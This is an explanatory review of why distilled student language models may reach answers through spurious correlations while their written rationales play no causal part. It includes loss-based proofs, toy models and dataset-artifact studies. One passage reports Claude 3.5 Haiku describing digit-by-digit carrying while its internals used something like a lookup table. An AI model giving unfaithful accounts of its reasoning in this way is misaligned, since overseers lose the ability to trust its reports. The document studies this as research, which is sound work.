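# Reasoning shortcuts in distilled language models: answers from correlations and explanations that do not produce them

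## Questions, answers and explanations in a distilled student

Developers often improve a small language model, the student, by training it on text from a larger one, the teacher. This is called distillation. The teacher answers a few thousand questions and writes an explanation for each answer, and the student learns to produce similar text. The explanation is called a rationale, or a chain of thought when it has several steps. A distilled student usually answers better than it did before and also explains its answers, but the explanation may have played no part in producing the answer.

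*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Picking strawberries means hours of bending, which hurts a bad back, so the answer is no. A student can write exactly that explanation and answer "no". But if it has learned from its training questions that "pain" near "enjoy" nearly always goes with "no", it would answer "no" whatever it wrote about bending, and a reader could not tell this from the output.

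That student is hypothetical. Wang and colleagues use the strawberry question to show how a teacher writes rationales, and they do not report a student answering it by word association. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) report a real and odder case. They trained a student of 1.3 billion parameters on explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3. One question was what magnets may be attracted to: clay pots, roofing nails, paper plates or plastic cutlery. The student wrote that magnets attract some metals but none of the four things on the list, and then correctly chose roofing nails. The word "metals" may have led it to choose the nails, but its explanation ruled out all four options.

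A pattern that links questions to answers in a dataset, without being a reason for the answer, is a spurious correlation. Amazon Science's *Teaching language models to reason consistently* gives a simple one: answer a "who?" question with the first proper name in the document, and you will be right surprisingly often. A reasoning shortcut is a learned path from question to answer that bypasses the stated rationale. (In neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit logical rules, the same phrase means something else: a network gets the right final labels while attaching the wrong meanings to the concepts in the rules.)

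### How the student learns

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which has two stages. The teacher generates a rationale for every training question, and the developers then fine-tune the student on the results, meaning they continue training an existing model on this narrower set of text.

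In Li and colleagues' version, GPT-3's prompt contained about ten worked examples for each dataset. They then sampled 30 rationales, each with its answer, for every training question. Where the dataset came with correct answers, they discarded the samples in which GPT-3 had answered wrongly, which removed between 34 and 45 per cent of the text, depending on the dataset. This filter checks only the answer, so a muddled explanation that ends with the right one stays in the training set. Xie and colleagues point out that distillation work commonly assumes such explanations are reliable, when many are not.

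Training on explanations still improved the student's accuracy. On QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physics such as friction, the student reached 83.8 per cent, against 59.0 per cent for a student trained on the answers alone. On OpenBookQA, the set of science questions that includes the magnet example, the figures were 67.0 and 60.2 per cent. These scores do not show whether the student uses its own explanation when it answers.

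The training objective is short enough to write out. Join the teacher's rationale and the answer into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and let $q$ be the question. Wang and colleagues give the standard loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

Here $P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$ is the probability the student assigns to the next token of the training text, given the question and every token before it. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss across all the examples.

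In this recipe the rationale $r$ comes before the answer $a$, so the sum splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P(r_i \mid q, r_{<i}) \; - \; \sum_{j} \log P(a_j \mid q, r, a_{<j})$$

The first part of the training loss falls as the student gets better at reproducing the teacher's rationales, and the second falls as it gets better at producing the right answer. The student can see both the question and the rationale when it answers, and the second part is equally low whichever of them it uses to get the answer right.

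### Plausible, correct and faithful

People tend to believe a good explanation, which causes much of the confusion between plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish the two. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led the model to its prediction. One of their examples, a component that learns to write explanations from examples of written explanations, is similar to the distilled student. Such training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

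Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The human evaluation by Li and colleagues therefore measures only how plausible the rationales are. They showed crowd workers pairs of rationales, without the final answers, and asked which was more coherent, more fluent and more likely to lead to a correct answer. The workers preferred the distilled student to the same model before distillation in 59 per cent of cases. They preferred it to a GPT-3 model about a hundred times its size in 47 per cent, which is impressive for so small a model and statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

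Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call a chain of thought faithful when it gives a correct causal account of the computation behind the output. The account must identify the factors that made the difference and say how they fit together, but it need not mention every internal operation. One of their requirements is that the steps matter. A step fails this test if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Another requirement is that the conclusion depends on the reasoning, and they warn that logically correct steps may have nothing to do with what led to the conclusion.

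A correct explanation can be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a case where researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model did part of the calculation with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a valid way to add, but the description leaves out the lookup table.

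A student's explanation can also be false but faithful, at least in principle. For example, the student might write that strawberries grow at shoulder height and answer "yes" because of that claim.

Comparing a student's text with a reference answer therefore cannot show whether its explanation produced its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of small models on synthetic problems, first sorts outputs by whether the reasoning is correct and whether the solution is. It acknowledges that even when both are correct, this comparison cannot separate genuine step-by-step reasoning from an explanation given after the fact. Its second definition therefore requires an intervention that changes the intermediate step to see whether the solution changes with it.

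Researchers often use "faithfulness" more loosely than this. Xie and colleagues measure it by having a language model judge whether the student's rationale supports the student's answer. This checks only whether the two texts agree, so the imaginary strawberry student would pass even though its answer does not depend on its rationale. Other measures come closer, but none observes the decision process directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls them all proxies. Because they rest on different assumptions, their results can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this kind of variation and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

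### Do the datasets contain such correlations?

A shortcut relies on a pattern in the data. The best-known evidence that datasets contain such patterns comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI, although without the premise it should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3 per cent. On the two MultiNLI test sets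 it scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, against about 35 per cent for that baseline.

The crowd workers' habits left patterns in SNLI that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. To write a false sentence quickly, workers added "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the picture were sleeping. For a true sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that could be true or false, they added a purpose or an adjective. Cats appear often in contradictions, probably because many of the photographs behind SNLI show dogs.

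The stronger models of the time, which saw both sentences, relied on the same artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues retested three of them. The best scored 86.5 per cent on SNLI overall, but 93.4 per cent on the items the hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 72.7 per cent on the rest. That last score is still far above chance, so the model had learned more than artifacts.

Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, ran a similar test on four datasets closer to the ones that distillation researchers use. They retrained models with part of each problem missing. These are the accuracies for RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, in per cent:

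| Dataset | What the model has to choose | Chance | Answer options, key text hidden | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | a practical solution to a goal | 50 | 73.5 | 79.5 |
| ARCT | the assumption that links a reason to a claim | 50 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| ARC (challenge set) | the answer to a school science question | 25 | 24.5 | 43.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | the answer to an everyday question | 20 | 21.8 | 73.8 |

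The hidden text is the goal in PIQA, the reason in ARCT (where the claim stays visible) and the question in the other two. On PIQA, the model chose solutions nearly as well without seeing the goal as with it. ARC appears free of shortcuts in the table, but a second model scored 34.4 per cent on it from the options alone, against 42.2 per cent with the question. CommonsenseQA appeared free of shortcuts with both models. Branco and colleagues could not identify what in the options gave the answers away. They searched PIQA and the other datasets but found no individual words or uneven label counts strong enough to explain the scores, and overlap with the models' earlier training text made little difference.

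Wang and colleagues cite both studies when they say that students take shortcuts, but the studies support this less strongly than the citations suggest. CommonsenseQA, one of the four datasets on which they trained their own students, did best in Branco and colleagues' test. However, hiding the question only exposes cues in the options. It would miss a habit of matching "bee" in a question with "swarm" in the list of answers, and it can't reveal shortcuts on a yes/no question like the strawberry one, where the options carry no information. These datasets make shortcuts likely, but a given student has to be tested to find out whether it takes one.

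Those studies are old and their models are tiny by current standards, but the artifacts persist and can be worse in text written by language models. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models, including GPT-4, the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had them write new hypotheses for part of the dataset. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached between 86 and 96 per cent accuracy, depending on which model had written them, compared with 72 per cent for the same kind of classifier on the human-written originals. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by describing people as "swimming in a pool", a phrase that appears more than 10,000 times in the training set it wrote. In ordinary distillation the teacher writes the rationales but not the questions, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason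 to expect stock patterns in whatever a teacher produces in bulk.

Filtering the questions does not remove the problem either. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reliably answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4 per cent on the remaining 8,128, below the 25 per cent expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to that, and two other models kept a smaller advantage. The other fourteen models that Ovcharov tested scored about what they would get from their tendency to favour one position in the list.

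GPT-5.6 is not necessarily cheating, however. In one of Ovcharov's examples, the correct option lets a child under 14 carry out "minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Telling which is correct requires knowledge of the civil code, which is roughly what the examination tests. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) make the case more generally in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave twelve models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All twelve beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC. They then read 180 of the reasoning traces. In some, the model used a crude trick, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more often it recalled relevant facts or inferred the missing question and answered that. When a model guessed at the missing ARC question, its guess matched the real one 83 per cent of the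 time if its answer was right and 9 per cent if its answer was wrong. This account of how the models answered relies on their own written reasoning. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on the traces before using them, but still call them only "soft evidence".

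## Why the training loss does not rule out the shortcut

The student does not have to use the rationale, even though the rationale comes before the answer in the standard recipe. The answer is a function of both the question and the rationale, and a function can ignore one of its inputs. Wang and colleagues warned that a student can take a shortcut even when the rationale is in its input. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) makes the same point about language models in general.

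### One rationale for each question

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train students to answer questions from scientific papers. Each training example is a question $q_i$, a document $D_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the document supports, and no question appears with more than one document. They give a short proof that if a student $f$ reads the documents and gets every training answer right, there is another student $g$ that never reads them and has exactly the same training loss.

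To construct $g$, copy what $f$ does on each training example and file it under the question alone:

$$p_g(\cdot \mid q_i) = p_f(\cdot \mid q_i, D_i)$$

Each training question has only one document, so $g$ has only one distribution to copy and no conflict arises. On questions outside the training set, $g$ can give any answer. The two students give every training answer the same probability, so their answer losses are equal. If they also agree on every token of the explanations, their explanation losses are equal too. They differ only when someone swaps the document, which may change $f$'s answer but cannot change $g$'s.

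Xu and colleagues state this for documents, but the proof also works for rationales. The teacher's rationale $r_i$ replaces $D_i$, and both students write rationales in the same way, so their losses on the rationale are equal. One student then answers from the question and the rationale, the other from the question alone, and their losses on the answer are also equal. This extension is not in their paper, but the only assumption it adds is that each question has one rationale and one answer.

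Many developers sample several rationales per question; Li and colleagues sampled 30. This doesn't rule out the shortcut if all the rationales end in the same answer. If $f$ gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 after one rationale and 0.81 after another, its average loss is 0.110. A student that ignores the rationales and always gives the average probability, 0.90, has a loss of 0.105. A question-only student can always do at least as well as $f$ in this way, because averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm never increases the loss.

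The proof is limited because the student $g$ is a lookup table, which is useless on a new question. To survive a test on fresh questions, a shortcut must be a rule that carries over to them, such as answering "no" when "pain" appears near "enjoy", and the dataset must contain that pattern. If it does, ordinary test questions distinguish the students no better than training questions do, because each test question also has a single right answer.

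*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models the size of GPT-2, trained on synthetic school mathematics with valid working. On problems like the training ones, right answers and valid working nearly always went together. On problems that needed more steps than any in training, they went together less reliably, and the mismatch grew with difficulty. This doesn't establish how the models reached their answers, since a model can write bad working and still do something useful internally. But agreement between answers and working on familiar problems was a poor guide to their agreement on harder ones.

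### The same question with two answers

The construction of $g$ breaks down as soon as one question appears with two different supports. Take the strawberry question again. One rationale says that picking means hours of bending, and its answer is "no". Another says that this farm grows its strawberries at shoulder height, and its answer is "yes". A student that sees only the question has to give both examples the same probabilities, $p_0$ for "no" and $p_1$ for "yes", and these cannot add up to more than 1. Its average loss on the pair is

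$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log p_0 + \log p_1) = -\log\sqrt{p_0 p_1} \;\ge\; \log 2 \approx 0.693$$

The inequality holds because $\sqrt{p_0 p_1}$ is at most the average of $p_0$ and $p_1$, which is at most one half. This is the second proposition of Xu and colleagues, again stated for documents. A question-only student minimises its average loss by giving each answer a probability of one half. If it stays 90 per cent confident in "no", its average loss rises to 1.20. If it always commits to a single answer, it gets at most half of the pair right. With $K$ supports for $K$ different answers, the bounds become $\log K$ and $1/K$, so for a question with five options the loss is at least 1.61 and the accuracy at most 20 per cent. A student that reads the support can bring its loss close to zero.

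Counterfactual training, in which the student also sees rationales for wrong answers, is based on this idea. But the bound applies only to the paired questions. If a tenth of the training examples come in such pairs, ignoring the support adds only about 0.07 to the average loss over the whole training set, and the student can still use shortcuts on the other examples.

### Two students with the same loss

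Xu and colleagues also give a toy model small enough to work by hand. A question has two possible answers, and the student's preference for the first is a logit, the logarithm of the odds. The logit is a sum of two contributions. One, $u$, comes from the question. The other, $v$, comes from the support, and it changes sign when the support favours the other answer. If training only ever shows the support for the first answer, the loss is

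$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(u+v)}\right)$$

The training loss depends on $u$ and $v$ only through their sum, $u+v$, so a student with $u=3$ and $v=1$ has the same loss as one with $u=0$ and $v=4$. If the support is reversed, the logit becomes $u-v$, and the student keeps the old answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-(u-v)})$.

| | Mostly the question ($u=3$, $v=1$) | Only the support ($u=0$, $v=4$) |
|---|---|---|
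| Training loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Probability of keeping the old answer after the reversal | 0.88 | 0.018 |
| Average loss over both supports | 1.07 | 0.018 |

Training on both supports would separate these students, as the last row shows. For any fixed $v$, the paired loss is lowest at $u=0$, where the question contributes nothing.

In the toy model, training also preserves any preference the student already has. A small increase in $u$ reduces the single-support loss by exactly as much as the same increase in $v$. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it raises both equally and leaves the difference $u-v$ unchanged. That difference determines the answer after a reversal. A student that begins at $u=2$, $v=0$ passes through $u=3$, $v=1$, and its probability of keeping the old answer stays at 0.88. One that begins with no preference reaches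 $u=2$, $v=2$ at the same loss, and its probability of keeping the old answer after a reversal is 0.5. Training makes both students much more confident without changing how they respond to contrary evidence. Real students can do worse. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, distillation made them more likely to keep an old answer, especially one they had favoured beforehand.

### How much the rationale can add

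The same limit can be put in terms of information. Suppose that the best guess from the question alone is right 90 per cent of the time on a set of yes/no questions. The uncertainty that remains is at most

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

per question, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. A rationale cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so it can supply at most 0.47 bits about the answer. In the units of the training loss this is about 0.33, the most that a student can gain on average by reading the rationale as well as the question. If the question alone gives 99 per cent accuracy, the limit falls to 0.08 bits.

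The real figure can be lower than these upper limits. If the question settles the answer in 80 per cent of cases and gives no clue in the other 20 per cent, the best guess is again right 90 per cent of the time, but the rationale can add only 0.2 bits per question, all of them in that 20 per cent. Both propositions are extreme cases of this calculation. The rationale can add zero bits when every question has one fixed answer, and one full bit, the $\log 2$ of the bound, when every question appears equally often with two opposite answers.

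In training, the teacher writes the rationale and may have information that the student lacks. In use, the student writes its own rationale from the question alone. If it always picks the most likely next token, the question completely determines the rationale, so the rationale adds no information. It can still be very useful, because writing down intermediate results splits a hard calculation into easier ones. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025), small transformers had to chain two facts, such as where a person works and where that company has its headquarters. Their training data included each fact separately but no chained questions about the people in the test. Models that wrote out the intermediate step got every test question right, while models trained to answer directly got none right.

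So every answer starts from the question, and the issue is whether it then passes through the written text or goes around it. Often both paths are open. Yamaguchi gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K dataset with different rationales in place:

| Rationale the model sees before answering | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| The dataset's own solution | 95 |
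| The model's own | 89 |
| None | 50 |
| One from a different problem | 43 |

The text clearly matters here, since the last row differs from the first. But when given a solution to a different problem, the model still got 43 per cent right, which it can only have done from the question. The rationale had less to add on CommonsenseQA, where the model scored 71 per cent without one and 78 per cent with its own. None of these figures shows which path the model takes on an ordinary question where both lead to the same answer.

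### Which path is easier to learn

The proofs show that a model can reach the same loss with or without the shortcut, but they don't show which solution training will find. It may not be the shortcut. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* describes very small transformers that learned to evaluate expressions such as $2 \times 9 - 19$, modulo 97, by writing the step $18 - 19$ and then the result. On clean data, a model could compute the result from the question, from the written step or from a mixture of the two, and reach the same loss. When the researchers replaced the first number in the step with a random one, the result nearly always changed with it. The models had learned to use the written step, although the loss did not require it.

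The researchers attribute this to simplicity, since one operation remains after the written step, while the question requires two. When they tested this by making the question harder and leaving the step unchanged, the models relied on the step more. Putting the step before the question made no difference. The models began to skip the written steps when the researchers corrupted a share of them in training. Below a threshold of corruption, the models kept using the step even though skipping it would have lowered the loss slightly, and above it they switched abruptly. For a distilled student, the simpler route depends on the task. In arithmetic it is often the written step, but in the strawberry example the word association is simpler than an argument about bending. The muddled rationales that remain in a distillation set are also the kind of noise that led the models to skip the step.

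*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that when several features each predicted the label perfectly in the training data, networks relied only on the simplest one. Changing the other features did not affect their predictions. This held across several architectures and on both synthetic data and images. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily the network can extract it, which it calls availability. Networks can rely more on the more available feature even when it predicts the label less well, and deeper networks show this bias more strongly.

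A small change to the toy model shows how availability could work. Suppose the cue in the question is twice as strong for the student as the cue in the rationale, so that a unit of weight on it moves the logit by 2 instead of 1. Gradient descent then changes that weight twice as fast, and each change has twice the effect on the logit, so $u$ grows four times as fast as $v$. Starting from zero, the student reaches $u=3.2$ and $v=0.8$, with the same training loss of 0.018 and a 92 per cent chance of keeping its answer after a reversal.

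Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, derive a race of this kind for a simplified state space model, an alternative to the transformer in which the trace of earlier text fades with distance. Their task has $P$ items, each with a usual label. Every training example lists some of the items with their labels, flips each label with probability $\epsilon$, and asks for one of the labels as listed. A model can memorise the usual labels and be right most of the time, or read the list and always be right. If $\alpha$ is the share of the signal that survives until the question, then at the start of training the ratio between the growth of reading and the growth of memorising is

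$$\frac{P\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}$$

With 100 items and one label in ten flipped, reading grows 31 times as fast as memorising when nothing fades ($\alpha = 1$), but only 0.28 times as fast when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The square comes from the same double effect as in the toy model. More items favour reading because one rule for reading labels works for all of them, while the model has to memorise each item separately. By analogy, a student should gain more from reading rationales when its questions are varied and no single word pattern covers many of them.

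Tong and colleagues also show that a model that is memorising eventually stops, after a time proportional to $1/(\alpha_0 \log(1/\alpha_0))$, where $\alpha_0$ is the initial value. Reducing $\alpha_0$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this take about five times as long. But the flipped labels in their task penalise memorising. A distillation set with one answer per question contains no such contradictions, so training on it may not push the model to stop memorising.

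More data helps only under the same condition. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to state the rule, plus the extra bits each example needs because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple rule gives the shortest description of a small dataset. A more complex but more accurate rule takes over once there are enough examples that the bits it saves on them outnumber the extra bits needed to state it. In tests on images of handwritten digits, where colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the label, networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

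On this account, a student learns to read rationales only if doing so saves more bits across the training examples than the rule for reading them adds. Suppose, for illustration, that this rule takes 1,000 bits more to state than a word association. If the association is right 90 per cent of the time, reading saves at most 0.47 bits per example, so it takes at least about 2,100 examples to make up the difference. At 99 per cent it takes more than 12,000. If the association is never wrong on the training set, no amount of similar data will make the student switch. Marty and colleagues warn that very large datasets can also lead a model to adopt complicated cues that fail elsewhere, such as the arbitrary watermarks in their images.

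Training time matters as well as data. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the loss and complexity of two strategies to predict almost perfectly which one a transformer would use at each stage of training. Complexity matters most at the start, and loss matters more as training goes on. The arithmetic models fit this pattern when 10 per cent of their written steps were corrupt. They first read the step, then became uncertain whenever it disagreed with the question, and finally skipped it, by which time skipping gave the lower loss.

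Pengmei and colleagues saw the reverse order. Their models had to compare or sort items by attributes they had learned, and the training traces contained no deliberate errors. Midway through training, the models often gave the right answer after a wrong trace, and the two came to agree only later. The gap was larger and lasted longer on harder problems. This result is a reason to train for longer, whereas the arithmetic result is a reason not to. The training data may explain the difference, since both sets of models ended with answers and steps in agreement when the steps were clean, but the arithmetic models did not when enough steps were corrupt. Pengmei and colleagues compared only the correctness of answers and traces and did not alter the traces to see whether the answers changed, so the late agreement is weaker evidence of dependence than the arithmetic result.

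A student may also use different paths for different questions. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) analyses a model that contains a memorising predictor and one that uses the context, and that uses whichever is predicted to do better on each input. Such a student would use its rationale to answer only some questions, and a single average over all questions would not show which ones.

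### What the student knew before

Most of these networks started from random parameters, whereas a distilled student starts from a pretrained language model, and what counts as a simple cue depends on what it has already learned. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this with versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. The fine-tuning tasks were ambiguous: a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word, and a grammatical feature fitted the training labels equally well. The models could represent both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but they began to rely mainly on the grammatical one only after more than a billion words. A distilled student may likewise be able to follow an argument and still answer without using it.

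Pretraining can also make the deeper cue easier to extract. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that GPT-3 models strongly preferred sentiment to punctuation when both predicted the labels equally well in a prompt's examples. Instructions to use the less preferred feature did not always overcome a strong preference. For fine-tuning, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a model's reliance on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for using it. Single-support data give no evidence for preferring the rationale, so the model relies on whichever feature is easier to extract.

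The closest parallel to distillation comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models relied on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had already learned. During tuning, this reliance rose and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The fall remained after the researchers removed the overlap between training and test facts, so the overlap did not explain it.

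Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall in context reliance to training examples whose context only repeats facts the model has already learned. Early in training, the examples that require their context have the highest loss, and they increase the model's attention to context. Once the model has learned those, it can reduce the remaining loss on the others by using facts stored in its weights, and its attention shifts away from the context again. This happened even when every training example came with a context. A student model trained on a dataset with a rationale for every question could likewise come to rely less on the rationales, if it can already answer most of the questions without them.

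## Explaining before, after or beside the answer

In self-rationalisation, the standard method, the student writes the rationale first and can see it when it answers. In post-rationalisation, it answers first and then explains its answer. In multi-task training, it produces either an answer or a rationale, depending on what the developer asks for, and cannot see one while it writes the other.

The table lists these, where $q$ is the question, $r$ is the rationale and $a$ is the answer. An arrow means the model has the item on the left in its context when it generates the item on the right.

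| Arrangement | What the model learns | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rationalisation | $P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$ | q → r, q → a, r → a |
| Post-rationalisation | $P(a \mid q)\,P(r \mid q, a)$ | q → a, q → r, a → r |
| Multi-task training | $P(a \mid q)$ and $P(r \mid q)$ | q → a, q → r |
| Pipeline | $P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid r)$ | q → r, r → a |

The pipeline is a variant with two models. One writes a rationale, and the other answers from the rationale without seeing the question.

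The best-known multi-task method comes from *Distilling Step-by-Step!* by Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023). They put a short prefix in front of each question, and the student writes a label or a rationale according to the prefix. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how much the rationales count. After training, a developer can ask for the answer alone.

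The term "self-rationalising" can mislead, because many researchers use it for any model that outputs both an answer and a rationale, whichever comes first. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) and *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) both use it for models that write the label first, which is post-rationalisation by the definitions above.

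### What the order settles

Since each token depends only on the tokens before it, nothing the student writes after its answer can change it. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) assumes this. It defines a mode in which the model gives a label and then a rationale, but does not score that mode separately, because the label comes first, as it does when the model gives no rationale.

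The finished text does not reveal whether the answer depended on the rationale. By the chain rule of probability, a model can produce any mixture of rationales and answers in either order:

$$P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r) = P(r, a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)\,P(r \mid q, a)$$

Suppose that a student answers the strawberry question 100 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and produces these outputs:

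| | Answers "no" | Answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that picking means bending | 81 | 9 |
| Writes that the plants are at shoulder height | 2 | 8 |

A self-rationalising student could produce this mixture by writing about bending 90 per cent of the time and about shoulder height otherwise, then answering "no" 90 per cent of the time after the first rationale and 20 per cent after the second. A post-rationalising student could produce the same mixture by answering "no" 83 per cent of the time and then choosing a rationale to fit the answer. If both are made to write about shoulder height, the self-rationalising student's rate of "no" falls to 20 per cent, but the post-rationalising student's rate stays at 83 per cent because it has already answered.

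A third student could write its rationale first, ignore it and still answer "no" 83 per cent of the time after either rationale. So a written rationale can affect the answer only if it comes first, but coming first does not guarantee that it will.

Rationales can also influence answers through training, whichever comes first. The same parameters produce both, so a student that learns to write about bending may learn to represent fruit picking as physical work, and its answers may then draw on that representation. Under post-rationalisation and multi-task training, this is the only way rationales can affect answers. A rationale written after the answer could still accurately describe what produced it, if both came from the same internal representation. But the influence comes from all the rationales in the training set, and the rationale a reader sees under a particular answer did not help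 produce that answer.

### What a pipeline gains and loses

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, made an early comparison of explaining before and after the answer. They had crowd workers explain the labels in SNLI, the natural language inference dataset with the "nobody" and "sleeping" artifacts, and trained small recurrent networks on the labels and explanations. Their answer-first network chose a label, then wrote an explanation that began with that label. It labelled 83.96 per cent of the test pairs correctly, against 84.01 per cent for the same network without explanations. Of the first 100 test pairs, it labelled 80 correctly, and Camburu and colleagues judged 35 per cent of its explanations for those 80 to be correct.

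Their explanation-first system was a pipeline whose second network received only the explanation. Label accuracy fell slightly, to 81.59 per cent, but the share of correct explanations rose to 50 per cent. A version with an attention mechanism, which lets the network use individual words of the input as it writes, reached 81.71 per cent label accuracy and 64 per cent correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues concluded that when the pipeline gets a label right, we can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons.

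These systems differed in how they were selected as well as in their order. Camburu and colleagues chose the answer-first network for its label accuracy and the pipeline for its fit to the human explanations. This difference could explain some of the improvement in the explanations.

A pipeline's answer depends on its rationale, but the first network can still choose a label by a shortcut and write something that sounds like an explanation for it, and the second can then read the label off. A network that saw only the human explanations recovered the correct label 96.83 per cent of the time, partly because crowd workers phrased them differently for each label. For example, "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." usually signals a neutral pair. Camburu and colleagues had already replaced the explanations that were little more than such templates, about 11 per cent of the total. One test pair described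 a doctor looking through medical manuals and a man eating a sandwich. All three systems correctly called this a contradiction, but one explained that a person cannot be "looking at a medical and a book at the same time".

Removing the direct route from the question to the answer also lowers accuracy, as Wiegreffe and colleagues showed with T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. They gave it human rationales and measured how well it answered with and without the question. On CoS-E, a set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, adding the question raised accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent in the three-option version and from 68.6 to 80.8 per cent in the five-option version. On e-SNLI the gain was only one point, probably because Camburu and colleagues had asked for explanations that made sense on their own. Rationales normally leave out what the question already contains, so the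 direct route that allows shortcuts also carries information the student needs.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested how closely the label-first model's labels and rationales were associated. In one test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the numerical representation of the input. On CoS-E, labels and rationales both withstood low levels of noise and deteriorated at about the same point. In the other test, they found the input words that mattered most to the label, hid them and retrained the model. This made the rationales worse than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most to the rationale likewise lowered label accuracy.

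The noise test is weak evidence. In the example that Wiegreffe and colleagues print, the model was writing gibberish by the time it lost the correct label, and noise that destroys the input will ruin both outputs even if they are unrelated. The test with hidden words is better because it shows that the label and the rationale rely on some of the same words. But a shortcut could pass it too. If "pain" produces the answer "no" and also prompts an explanation about pain, both outputs depend on the same word. Wiegreffe and colleagues call both properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Since the label came first, any association must arise because the rationale depends on the label or because both depend on the question.

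### Why developers put the answer first

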